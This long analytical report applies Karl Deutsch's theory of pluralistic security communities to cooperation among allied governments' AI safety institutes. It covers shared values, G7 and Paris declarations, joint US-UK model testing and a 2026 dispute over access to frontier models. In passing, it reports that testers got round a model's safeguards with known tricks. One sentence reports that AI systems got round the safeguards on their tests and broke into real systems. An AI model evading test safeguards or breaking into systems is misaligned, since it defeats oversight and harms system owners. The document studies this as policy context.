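# AI safety cooperation among allied states as a pluralistic security community

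## What is a pluralistic security community, and how can one be recognised?

A security community is a group of people or states who dependably expect to settle their disputes without large-scale force. It is pluralistic if its members keep separate, sovereign governments. The political scientist Karl Deutsch and seven co-authors developed the idea in *Political Community and the North Atlantic Area* (1957), a study of how some groups of countries had stopped expecting war among themselves.

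Since 2023, several allied governments have set up public bodies that test advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and these bodies have started to work together. This cooperation superficially resembles what Deutsch had in mind, because it involves independent states that face a common danger and whose officials are in regular contact. Whether the resemblance goes deeper depends on the criteria in his 1957 book, which are easy to misread.

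### The problem and the definitions

Deutsch and his colleagues wanted to find ways in which "men some day might abolish war" (quoted in Robert Bewick's student essay *Considering its Eurocentric origins, can the Security Communities theory be successfully applied*, E-IR, 2010). In 1953-54, Deutsch joined a group at Princeton that was looking for what separate histories of community-building had in common (Taylor and Russett, *Karl W. Deutsch*, 2020). He then combined the group's findings with his own theory (National Academy of Sciences, *Karl Wolfgang Deutsch*, 2024). Deutsch and his colleagues drew conditions from the past cases and asked how far the countries around the North Atlantic met them. In an appendix, they counted the trade and mail among fifteen of those countries. *Security Communities* (Adler and Barnett, 1998) credits another member of the group, Richard Van Wagenen, with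 coining the term "security community".

Members of a security community have a real assurance that they "will not fight each other physically" and will settle their disputes in some other way. This assurance rests on a sense of community, the shared belief that they must and can resolve common problems by peaceful change, which means resolving them, normally through institutions, "without resort to large-scale physical force". The book also describes the sense of community in emotional terms, as mutual sympathy, trust and "we feeling", and adds a less emotional element, "mutually successful predictions of behavior".

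Members of such a community can still quarrel bitterly. British and Icelandic ships rammed each other over fishing rights in the 1970s, but the two countries, both members of NATO, stayed well short of war. Deutsch set no minimum number of peaceful years. He and his colleagues called reaching this condition "integration" and described it as "a matter of fact, not of time". Two states are integrated if neither fears war with the other or prepares for it, however recently that came about. An observer should therefore look at what people fear and what armies plan for, and treat friendly speeches as weak evidence.

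Deutsch's group found two forms of security community. In an amalgamated one, previously independent units merge under a common government, as the American states did, while in a pluralistic one the governments stay legally separate. *Karl Deutsch and the Study of Political Science* (Pfaltzgraff, 1972) gives the United States and Canada, and France and Germany since the Second World War, as examples of the pluralistic form.

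Drawing on historical cases, *Political Community and the North Atlantic Area* describes pluralistic security communities, whose members remain separate states, as "somewhat easier to attain and easier to preserve" than amalgamated ones, whose members merge. Amalgamation is much harder because people have to accept common institutions, stay loyal to them and keep them working. Sweden and Norway could not sustain their union, which ended in 1905, but they have lived in peace as two states ever since. Pluralistic communities therefore offered "a more promising approach to the elimination of war over large areas".

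### What the pluralistic type requires

Two conditions for a pluralistic security community are well attested. The member states need "compatibility of major values relevant to political decision-making", and their governments must be able to respond to one another's "needs, messages, and actions" "quickly, adequately and without resort to violence". Bewick's E-IR essay adds a third, mutual predictability of behaviour. This is the least certain of the three, because the essay paraphrases it but quotes the other two, and some summaries of the book list only two. This matters little, since the book already includes successful prediction in its account of the sense of community.

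Under the first condition, values must be compatible but need not be identical, and only values that bear on political decisions count. Deutsch's team looked for these values among the "politically relevant strata" of each country, so a poll of the whole population may not show whether the condition is met. The team also found that values had the most political effect once people had built them into institutions and habits. Later scholars have tested the value condition statistically, with mixed results.

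Responsiveness is a capacity, which makes it harder to observe than a treaty. Governments may ignore each other's letters despite having signed an agreement, or reply the same afternoon without one. Observers can judge responsiveness by how long a government takes to answer another's messages or concerns, and whether the answer deals with the problem.

The 1957 book lists a multiplicity and balance of transactions as one of the conditions for *amalgamation*, alongside a distinctive way of life, high social and geographic mobility, a broadening political elite and several others. Transactions are countable exchanges such as trade, mail, travel or joint research. Deutsch's theory is often presented as a three-part test of values, responsiveness and dense transactions, which mixes the conditions for amalgamation with those for a pluralistic community. Transactions also matter in his wider theory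 of integration, in which communication holds groups together and a growing flow between two societies, compared with the flow inside each, may indicate that a new community is forming. Heavy traffic between two states is therefore useful evidence, but the 1957 book does not require a pluralistic community to have it in every field.

### Counting transactions

Raw counts mislead, because big countries exchange more with everybody. Savage and Deutsch (1960), in *A Statistical Model of the Gross Analysis of Transaction Flows*, dealt with this by asking what the flows would look like if no country had any preference among its partners. Their model takes the totals that each country sends and receives, works out the flow to expect between every pair under complete indifference, and compares the actual flow with it. They illustrated it with the trade of the North Atlantic area in 1928. The usual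 summary of the comparison is the index of relative acceptance:

RA = (actual flow − expected flow) / expected flow

In an invented example, officials in state A send 200 exchanges abroad in a year, counting shared reports, staff visits and joint tests. State B receives 10% of all such exchanges among the countries in the study, so if A were indifferent, B would get 20 of the 200. B gets 50, so RA = (50 − 20) / 20 = 1.5, or 150% more than expected from B's share of all exchanges. An RA of zero means indifference, and −1 means that A sends B nothing. If B received 25% of all exchanges, the same 50 would give an RA of zero.

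The example is slightly simplified because it ignores the fact that no country exports to itself. B's share should be calculated after removing A's own share of receipts. If A receives 20% of all exchanges, B's 10% is an eighth of what is left, so the expected figure rises to 25 and RA falls to 1.0. The full model makes this correction for all pairs together, so that the expected flows add up to every country's real totals. Other statisticians later modified the procedure, in part to handle pairs of countries that face restrictions on their trade.

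Even when calculated properly, the index has limits that matter for AI. It is unstable when numbers are small. If indifference predicts 0.5 joint tests a year and two take place, RA is 3, and one cancelled test would bring it down to 1. The index also does not show why two countries prefer each other, which could be because of a shared language or border. Adler and Barnett point out that interaction creates enemies as well as friends, so the quality of exchanges needs as much attention as their number.

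### The revision of 1998

Emanuel Adler and Michael Barnett admired Deutsch's idea, but they thought that the emphasis on counting had drawn attention away from the social relations behind the counts, and that Deutsch had paid too little attention to international organisations, political elites and state power. They keep the core of his idea, defining a pluralistic security community as a transnational region of sovereign states whose people maintain dependable expectations of peaceful change. They also explain where those expectations come from. In their account, something such as a common threat or a new technology pushes states to coordinate. Transactions, organisations and learning then influence one another, usually with a powerful state or coalition at the centre, until the people involved trust each other and come to share an identity.

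They sketch this as three stages.

- **Nascent.** Governments are not trying to build a community. They want more security or cheaper dealings with each other, and because they do not yet trust each other they set up organisations to check that everyone keeps their word.
- **Ascendant.** Networks thicken. States share intelligence and buy weapons on the assumption that they will depend on each other, while the checking bodies start to matter less.
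- **Mature.** War between members has become hard to imagine. Borders have no fortifications against fellow members, worst-case military planning leaves them out, and governments define threats in common.

A mature community can be loose, where members only expect peace with one another and restrain themselves accordingly, or tight, where they also pool military resources and come close to governing jointly.

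The emphasis on identity changes which states qualify. Deutsch counted the United States and Mexico as a security community from the early 1940s. In Adler and Barnett's volume, Guadalupe Gonzalez and Stephan Haggard agree that the two states seem to have ruled out force, but find too little trust and shared identity to meet the 1998 definition. Sean Shore's chapter finds that the United States and Canada demilitarised their border for ordinary reasons of power politics and developed a common identity afterwards, including a proud myth about the longest unfortified border. The 1957 definition is the better starting point for this report because its conditions are fewer and easier to check, though the 1998 definition is more useful on organisations and change over time.

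A security community of either kind differs from an alliance, which is an agreement to act together against an outside threat and need not rest on trust or shared values. Greece and Turkey have been NATO allies since 1952 but have come close to fighting each other more than once. Sweden stayed out of NATO until 2024, yet its neighbours did not prepare for a Swedish attack. The political scientist Mark Webber, recommending the 1957 book on Five Books, credits it with examining how the Atlantic democracies became "not just allies but members of a political community". Adler and Barnett concede that a security organisation in the nascent stage looks almost exactly like an alliance. Later the difference shows in whether members see each other's weapons as a threat. When France left NATO's integrated command in the 1960s and kept its own nuclear force, the other members did not take this as a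 threat to their survival.

### Where AI safety institutes come in

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Britain opened one in November 2023 and now calls it the AI Security Institute (AISI). Its American counterpart, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Such institutes examine frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, sometimes before release. They check, for example, whether a model could help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon, and how easily a user can get round its safeguards. They also develop the tests, which itself takes research. AISI and CAISI do not license models, and their access depends heavily on agreements with the companies that develop them. The two governments signed a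 memorandum on joint work in 2024, and an international network of institutes followed the same year.

Deutsch set out to explain how states stop expecting war with one another. Most of these allies had stopped decades before anyone built a frontier model, so AI cooperation cannot have created the community and must be related to it in some other way.

AI safety cooperation may be a *product* of the community, because governments that already trust each other find it easy to share sensitive test results. If so, states that have long shared intelligence should share the most about AI, and they should have started quickly and with little formal monitoring of each other. Evidence that institutes sought out partners for their technical skill and passed over close allies with little to offer would cast doubt on this explanation.

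Or it may be a *support*, something that helps sustain the community. This is much harder to show, and even a long list of joint publications would not settle it. Confidence that Britain and the United States will not fight can hardly rise further, so a researcher would have to look for side effects, such as officials consulting each other earlier on other subjects because they met through AI testing, or working links that last through a change of government while others decay. The researcher would also want to compare pairs of allies that cooperate on AI with similar pairs that do not.

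AI could also be a *test* of such a community. Suppose one ally restricts another's access to advanced chips, or an institute finds a serious danger in a model from a friendly country's leading company. If the governments answered each other quickly, negotiated a settlement and kept exchanging information, that would be evidence of responsiveness under strain. If a government instead used its partner's dependence on its models to coerce that partner, that would be evidence against it. But a breakdown in cooperation would show only that responsiveness was poor in one field, because members of a security community go on competing and could stop cooperating on AI altogether without anyone starting to fear an invasion. To conclude that the community had ended, we would need to see its members fearing attack from each other again or making military plans against each other.

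All three readings assume that the community is sound, and the dispute over Greenland has made that assumption less safe. Greenland is a self-governing part of the Kingdom of Denmark, and Denmark and the United States are both founding members of NATO. In January 2025 Donald Trump, then president-elect, declined to rule out military or economic coercion to gain control of the island. A year later he threatened Denmark and seven other European countries with tariffs over Greenland, then dropped the threat within days and said the United States would not use force.

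Scholars have argued before about whether the Atlantic community was breaking up. Koschut, in *Eine Gemeinschaft der Gemeinschaften*, lists six works from 2005 to 2010 on its condition after the Iraq war, and proposes treating it as a community made up of smaller communities. This model fits the Greenland case fairly well, because it allows one relationship to weaken while others hold. The dispute has so far stayed peaceful, which is some evidence that the community survives. But Deutsch's definition requires assurance that members will not fight each other, and once an ally's leader has refused to rule out force, Danish planners have to consider a possibility that members of a mature security community are supposed to be able to dismiss. The expectation of peaceful change is therefore less dependable than it was, at least between Washington and Copenhagen.

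## Do the allies share the values that decide AI policy?

Deutsch required compatible values only where they affect political decisions, so two allies can regulate AI very differently and still meet his condition. They would fail it if one ally's values led it to decisions the other could not accept. Two later studies of security communities reached different conclusions about how much weight the condition deserves.

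### Two tests of the value condition

In 1986 the political scientist Michael Haas compared successful and unsuccessful regional organisations in Asia and the Pacific on twelve variables from Deutsch. The seven organisations included the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), the South Pacific Forum and the defunct Southeast Asia Treaty Organization. Compatibility of main values was the variable with a statistically significant link to success.

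Seven cases are very few for twelve variables. Suppose two of the seven succeeded and only those two had compatible values. Chance alone would produce this match one time in 21, just under the usual 5% significance threshold. A single exception would raise that probability to at least 14%. If twelve unrelated variables each had a 1-in-21 chance of matching, the probability that at least one matched would be about 44%.

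The scoring is also open to argument. South Asian governments founded their association, one of the seven, only in December 1985, so it had almost no record to judge. ASEAN is a more serious problem. Haas (2013), in *Successful Security Communities*, still credits it with a pivotal role in reducing conflict, while Chang, in *Essence of security communities*, argues that it is not a security community. With so few cases, reclassifying ASEAN could undo the result.

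In *Security Communities and Their Values* (2007), Andrej Tusicisny used surveys of the general public's beliefs and distinguished regions where only war between states has become unlikely from those where civil war is unthinkable as well. He concluded that scholars had overestimated the role of liberal values and of general trust, roughly the belief that most people can be trusted. But large cross-national surveys of values began only in the 1980s, long after Western Europe had become a security community, so they cannot show which values helped to build it. They also cover whole populations, whereas Deutsch cared most about the politically active part of them.

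The two findings may be compatible, because Haas asked whether the members' values fitted together and Tusicisny asked whether people held certain values. A group of conservative monarchies could have compatible values but few of the ones Tusicisny asked about. Belous (2019), writing about ASEAN, similarly treats support for liberal ideas as only a trigger and gives more weight to common goals and shared values. For AI policy, the allies therefore need to agree, at least roughly, on which harms governments should prevent and who may overrule a developer, even though most of them are liberal democracies.

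### The Hiroshima Process

The G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, with the EU taking part) agreed on common texts on these questions in 2023. Its leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in Japan that May. On 30 October they published eleven voluntary guiding principles for organisations that develop advanced AI, and a voluntary code of conduct that covers the same points in more detail.

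Most of the code deals with risk. It asks developers to test a model throughout its life, partly by red-teaming, in which testers try to make it do harm. Developers should also watch for misuse after release, publish what the model can and cannot do, share information about incidents, and protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) from theft. Other points cover safety research, technical standards, personal data, intellectual property, and labels for AI-generated content. One asks developers to prioritise problems such as climate change and global health, which has little to do with safety. The G7 also wrote that nobody should develop systems that undermine democratic values or pose substantial risks to human rights.

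At first there was no regular way to see what companies were doing about any of this. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, piloted a reporting framework in 2024 and opened it in February 2025. Companies answer a seven-part questionnaire that covers, among other things, how they identify risks, who inside the company is responsible for those risks and how they handle incidents. The OECD publishes the answers so that readers can compare them. Twenty organisations reported in the first round that spring, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and a large group from Japan. The OECD does not audit the answers, and companies face no penalty for answering vaguely or not taking part.

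This is modest evidence of compatible values. Seven governments with different legal traditions agreed on a list of dangers and on what a careful developer should do about them, and the list is specific enough that a government indifferent to AI risk would have had little reason to sign it. But signing required almost nothing of them. No government had to change a law, and the G7 stated that jurisdictions could take "their own unique approaches", which left the EU free to legislate without the United States doing the same. The company reports are even weaker evidence of what governments value, since companies wrote them.

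The G7 summit at Evian, France, in June 2026 was a harder test. Days before it, Anthropic closed off its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company said it did so because the US government had demanded, on security grounds, that foreigners have no access to them, according to B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026), a Danish news report that draws on Reuters and AFP. Europeans wanted checks on American dominance, according to the headline of ABC News' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026). The leaders promised closer cooperation on the risks and opportunities of advanced AI, and discussed giving countries outside the United States access to American models as "trusted partners".

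The Hiroshima code is written for developers and does not cover what one G7 government owes another when it controls access to the best models. *G7 AI talks reveal trust gap behind US model power* (Li, 2026) observed that US strategic interests were increasingly shaping the global rules that AI companies were asking for.

Later that year, on 20 October, the G7's digital ministers met online. The meeting produced a chair's statement on the safety of frontier AI, with a high-level expert group as one option for further work (春夏冬, 2026, *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*). A chair can usually issue such a statement without every member agreeing to each line, so it is weaker evidence of consensus than a joint declaration. Governments still cite the Hiroshima Process as a common reference when they write new texts.

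### Who signed what

Governments have had three more chances since early 2025 to sign a common text on AI. At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, about sixty countries, including China, endorsed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom declined. In his speech there, US Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation" could kill a transformative industry. The British government objected that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. The two governments thus refused the same text for nearly opposite reasons.

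The second text came on 21 September 2026, after AI systems had got round the safeguards on their tests and broken into real systems. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission as its first signatories. They want companies to accept mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks, and they want governments to report serious incidents to each other. They also want UN members to explore a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Japan, China and India had not signed a day later.

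Three of those six signed the next declaration, which nine governments and nine companies signed in Paris on 9 November. It appears as a "call" in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists all the signatories. The governments are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and the companies include Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The US and Chinese governments did not sign, nor did Google or Meta, according to Nichols (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The G7's foreign ministers were meeting in Paris that same day, so the United States had an occasion to sign.

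| G7 member | Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Call for Control, first signatories, September 2026 | Paris Declaration, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| France | Yes | No | Yes |
| Germany | Yes | Yes | No |
| Italy | Yes | No | No |
| Japan | Yes | No | Yes |
| United Kingdom | No | No | Yes |
| United States | No | No | No |

Only Canada signed all three, and only the United States signed none. The other members do not divide into camps with different values. Germany signed in September but not in November, and it is unlikely to have stopped caring about AI safety in between. Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates signed the Call and Britain did not, but they are unlikely to be closer to Canada in their political values than Britain is. Timing, wording and the choice of host probably explain much of the pattern.

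The wording almost certainly mattered. The Call's signatories ask for mandatory testing. In the Paris Declaration, the first of the three texts that London signed, developers agree to "support" independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements. The proposal for an international institution is gone, and governments will instead explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Some parts of the declaration are firmer, such as the developers' commitment to build mechanisms that can shut down models under their control, even during training and internal use. Signatories also promise "strict compliance" with safety standards, but "competent national authorities" set or recognise those standards, so each government still decides how strict to be. The French safety group CeSIA said the text lacked teeth, according to *AI firms sign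 Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### A division over values, or over means?

The United States is the difficult case for the claim that the allies share these values. Donald Trump told foreign leaders on 19 November 2026 that AI's "bad elements" need careful management, but also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, legally requires the developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

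One can see this as a disagreement over means, in which Washington and Brussels fear much the same things but Washington doubts that general regulation is a good way to prevent them. The EU's duties overlap heavily with the Hiroshima code, which the United States helped to write. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for federal evaluation of frontier models for national security risks, and CAISI does that work. California, where several of the leading developers are based, passed a law in September 2025 that makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Most of the big American developers also signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which helps them show that they comply with the Act, although Meta refused.

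The argument that the allies are divided over values starts with the United States' refusal to sign even non-binding texts. The statement of February 2025 created no rules, so a government that objected only to binding regulation could have signed it. American officials have also objected to shared authority. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". Disagreement over who may make binding decisions about a technology concerns political values in Deutsch's sense, and a compromise over testing methods would not settle it.

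The restriction on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 complicates both accounts. Barring every foreigner from using a model is about as blunt a control as a government can impose, so the administration does not oppose intervention as such. It intervened to protect American security and treated allied citizens as part of the risk. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, responded at Evian that it was in the common interest for citizens and companies to be able to use the best models safely. B.T. also quotes her as saying that the EU and the United States would have to be strong partners on AI. The two sides seem to agree that such models are dangerous but disagree about whom safety policy should protect, which is a deeper disagreement than one about fines or licences.

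Pew Research Center (2025), in *How People Around the World View AI*, surveyed 25 countries in spring 2025, with more than 28,000 respondents outside the United States. A median of 55% trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, 53% trusted the EU, 37% the United States and 27% China. Among Americans, 44% trusted their own government to do this and 47% did not. These figures measure confidence in regulators, not agreement with their aims, and they predate the incidents and the access dispute of 2026. Still, they suggest that an American president who opposes regulation is not expressing a settled national value, and that many people abroad would be uneasy about letting the United States set the rules.

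The evidence fits the first interpretation better on the dangers of AI, and the second better on who should have authority over it. The allies agree enough about cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that escape control to draft common lists of what developers should do. They disagree about whether anyone outside a state should have a say over its developers, and about what that state owes its allies when it restricts a model. The EU has put its view of AI risk into law, and Deutsch's team found that values matter most when they are settled in this way. American federal policy still depends heavily on who is president. The United States joined the Hiroshima code under Joe Biden and refused to sign the Paris statement fifteen months later under Donald Trump. That change was too quick to reflect a deep shift in national values, but it means the allies cannot count on their current agreement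 to last.

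## Do the AI safety institutes respond to one another, and how much passes between them?

Signing a list of dangers is easy for a government, but responsiveness, Deutsch's other condition, is harder because it requires governments to answer their partners' needs quickly and adequately, even when they would rather not. The American and British institutes have worked together longer than most, but a dispute between their governments in autumn 2026 strained that cooperation.

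### The memorandum of 2024

The two governments signed a memorandum of understanding on 1 April 2024. According to the summary in the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), their institutes intended to develop a shared approach to testing models, including the methods and infrastructure. They also planned to run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, do technical research together, "explore" staff exchanges, and share information from across their work as far as national laws and their contracts allowed.

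The summary describes almost all of this as what the partners "intend" to do. Governments usually choose a memorandum over a treaty because it creates no legal duties, and this summary sets no deadline, budget or procedure for settling disagreements. Under the exception for contracts, a British official might be unable to share a result with an American colleague because AISI's agreement with a company forbids it. The summary also contains no promise that either government will help the other's institute get unreleased models.

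Even so, the institutes started quickly. Within three months, the British institute had tested a near-final version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and shared its results with the American one, according to a passage in the forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* that appears to come from Anthropic's model card.

### The joint tests

In late 2024 the institutes did more than the memorandum required by jointly testing two models before their release, first an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* covers biology, hacking, software development and the strength of the model's safeguards. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* covers all of these except safeguards. In the table, bracketed figures are the best scores among the older models that each institute used for comparison.

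| Model and skill | American institute | British institute |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, hacking | 32.5% of 40 public challenges (35%) | 36% of apprentice-level tasks (29%) |
| o1, hacking | 45% of the same number of challenges (35%) | 36% of apprentice-level tasks (46%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, software | 57% of the best human improvement to a machine-learning model (48%) | 66% of software engineering tasks (64%) |
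| o1, software | 48% of the best human improvement (49%) | 50% of software engineering tasks (67%) |

Both institutes also got round Sonnet's safeguards with known tricks. The American testers found that Sonnet mostly did worse than human experts on multiple-choice biology research questions, but sometimes did better when it had specialist software. The British institute withheld its biology results for both models.

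"Joint" overstates how closely the American and British institutes worked together on testing. They described their work as "separate but complementary tests", and MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) describes the first round as parallel testing. Each institute used its own tasks, and they got opposite results on o1's hacking ability. The American institute found that o1 solved 18 of 40 challenges, four more than any earlier model, while the British one found that it did ten percentage points worse than the best earlier model. NIST warns that small differences may be noise, and the version of o1 they tested had trouble using software tools.

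Even one institute's scores were hard to compare from month to month. In November, none of the four models in the British hacking test solved more than 36% of the apprentice-level tasks. In December, one of the same four reached 46%, presumably because the institute had changed how it ran the models. The two governments were clearly still far from a shared approach to evaluation, but they published their conflicting numbers side by side, which they would hardly have done if each had been afraid of embarrassing the other.

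Both institutes then dropped "safety" from their names. The British institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, according to a note added to UK AISI's *Pre-deployment evaluation of Anthropic’s upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024). It also turned further towards crime and national security. The American institute became CAISI that June. The Commerce Department made it the industry's main point of contact in government and told it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. That task is awkward for a body that is also supposed to work closely with foreign governments.

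The US center has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, says the center has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

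By 2025 much of the visible work was between each institute and the companies. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the American institute looking for security flaws in an AI agent, while the British institute tries to break the safeguards against biological misuse and meets OpenAI's staff about once a week. OpenAI refers to "allied governments", but the work it describes is two separate collaborations, each with OpenAI. The White House could therefore cut off the British institute just by asking the companies to stop working with it.

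### The dispute of autumn 2026

The White House had been moving in this direction since June, when its export control order led Anthropic to close off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It then asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a few government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. Officials were worried about the models' hacking abilities, and OpenAI agreed to the request, according to Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. By mid-July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from both developers, according to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026).

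In September the restrictions reached Britain's AISI. Anthropic did not give AISI its new Mythos 5.1, which it was offering only to "a set of U.S. organizations". On 24 September, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep their new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report the next day (Stan 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Trump and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, had met at the United Nations two days before Politico's report.

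American officials gave two reasons. One was that they wanted to make sure US systems were safe before sharing the models with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A model that is very good at finding software flaws gives anyone with early access a head start, so a government has good reason to patch its own systems first. But this concern justifies a short delay better than it justifies treating an ally's testers as a risk.

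A senior official gave the other reason, which was that "they're American companies" and that the same policy had applied to every new frontier model. The claim about the policy is hard to reconcile with the record. AISI had typically tested models before their release, as Kelly (2026) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, and the policy was only about three months old if Axios is right about the June request.

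Britain dealt with the matter mostly in private, with the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbying Washington. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Mythos 5.1. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed its decision. Developers could again give AISI early access without coming into conflict with the administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

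Nobody has fully explained the reversal. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, relays the Telegraph's report that it followed Narayan's lobbying. This is plausible, but it rests on one newspaper's account and makes the British government look good. American agencies may instead have finished their reviews, which would have ended the request under its own terms. The administration's general attitude may also have been shifting, since two days earlier Trump's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents.

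The length of the dispute is uncertain too. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, write that access returned after 17 days, which is exactly the time between the two newspaper reports. AISI had probably been without access for longer, because Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1. Anthropic and OpenAI had also released three other models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol and Luna, on 22 September. If AISI had not tested them by then, it missed the chance to find problems before the public started using them.

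This was arguably a case of responsiveness. The White House gave way on access in two and a half weeks, which is fast for a change in national security policy. Britain got what it wanted through ordinary contact between governments, apparently without threats or retaliation, even though the two countries openly disagreed about regulation. Burnham had just promised the UN that he would use Britain's G20 presidency to seek common safety standards, while Trump wanted American developers largely to police themselves.

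The episode can also be read the opposite way, as showing Britain how little it controls. AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that it can no longer take its privileged access for granted. The White House has not published any promise to consult Britain next time. Deutsch's team also expected members of a security community to predict one another's behaviour successfully, and after September British officials cannot safely predict that their access will continue.

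In Deutsch's terms, the American response was quick and peaceful but only partly adequate, because it removed the restriction without making Britain any less exposed to another one. If Washington restricts access again and Britain has to lobby from scratch, the second reading will look much stronger.

### Unequal partners

The United States could act alone because its companies build the models that AISI most wants to test. Britain has no similar leverage over Washington. Deutsch's team found that a community does not need an even balance of power. In their historical cases, integration tended to grow around strong core states, which had to be able to attend to the needs of weaker states as well as act on their own. American dominance in AI is therefore compatible with the theory, as long as Washington continues to attend to its allies' needs.

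The United States also depends on Britain to some extent. The British institute, AISI, has about eight times the money of the American one, and other national institutes and independent evaluators, some of them in the United States, use its testing software, Inspect. If American officials shut AISI out, they lose a well-funded second opinion on their own companies' models. But Britain cannot easily use this as leverage, because Inspect is open source, so anyone can keep using it, and refusing to test American models would hurt Britain first.

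Britain and Canada are a more equal pair, because neither is home to the leading developers and so neither can do to the other what Washington did to London. On 13 October 2026, two days after the Telegraph's report, they renewed their institutes' May 2024 partnership. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), they will work on compatible security standards, regularly exchange information about frontier models, and send sensitive reports through the channels of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

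Yet almost two and a half years after the first agreement, the two governments are still "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. The United States and Britain completed two joint tests within nine months of their memorandum. The difference probably comes from what each partner had to offer. The United States had relationships with the companies that mattered, and Britain had a large team of testers. The use of Five Eyes channels suggests that old trust makes new cooperation easier, but the United States, which belongs to the same alliance, still shut AISI out.

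### The Network

The two memorandum partners also belong to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya and Singapore have no mutual defence treaty with the United States, and the EU is not a state, so the Network's membership does not exactly match that of any alliance.

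The network's first joint exercise was deliberately easy. In October and November 2024, teams from the United States, Britain and Singapore ran Meta's Llama 3.1 405B through three public tests, one of mathematics, one of reading comprehension and one of general knowledge in fourteen languages. The first two were probably too easy to tell good models apart. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* explains that this did not matter because the teams wanted to learn how to run a test together, not produce new results. The teams' experts met weekly and recorded their choices.

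Members ran two more exercises in 2025. In the first, led by Singapore, they checked two open-weight models in ten languages and found that safeguards varied with the language. In the second, they tried out tests for AI agents, concentrating on problems of method. Singapore led the work on data leaks and fraud, and Britain led the work on hacking. Members learned useful things together, but none of the three exercises required a government to share a secret.

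In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, a release from the British technology ministry (DSIT), presents the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement. The new name is also easier to accept for a government that dislikes talk of AI safety.

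Since then, the members have agreed on technical matters. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from February 2026, lists eight areas of agreement. For example, the members agree that evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, and report how uncertain their results are. Five questions remained open, including how much evaluators should reveal about tests of dangerous abilities and whether every test needs a theory of how the ability being tested could lead to harm.

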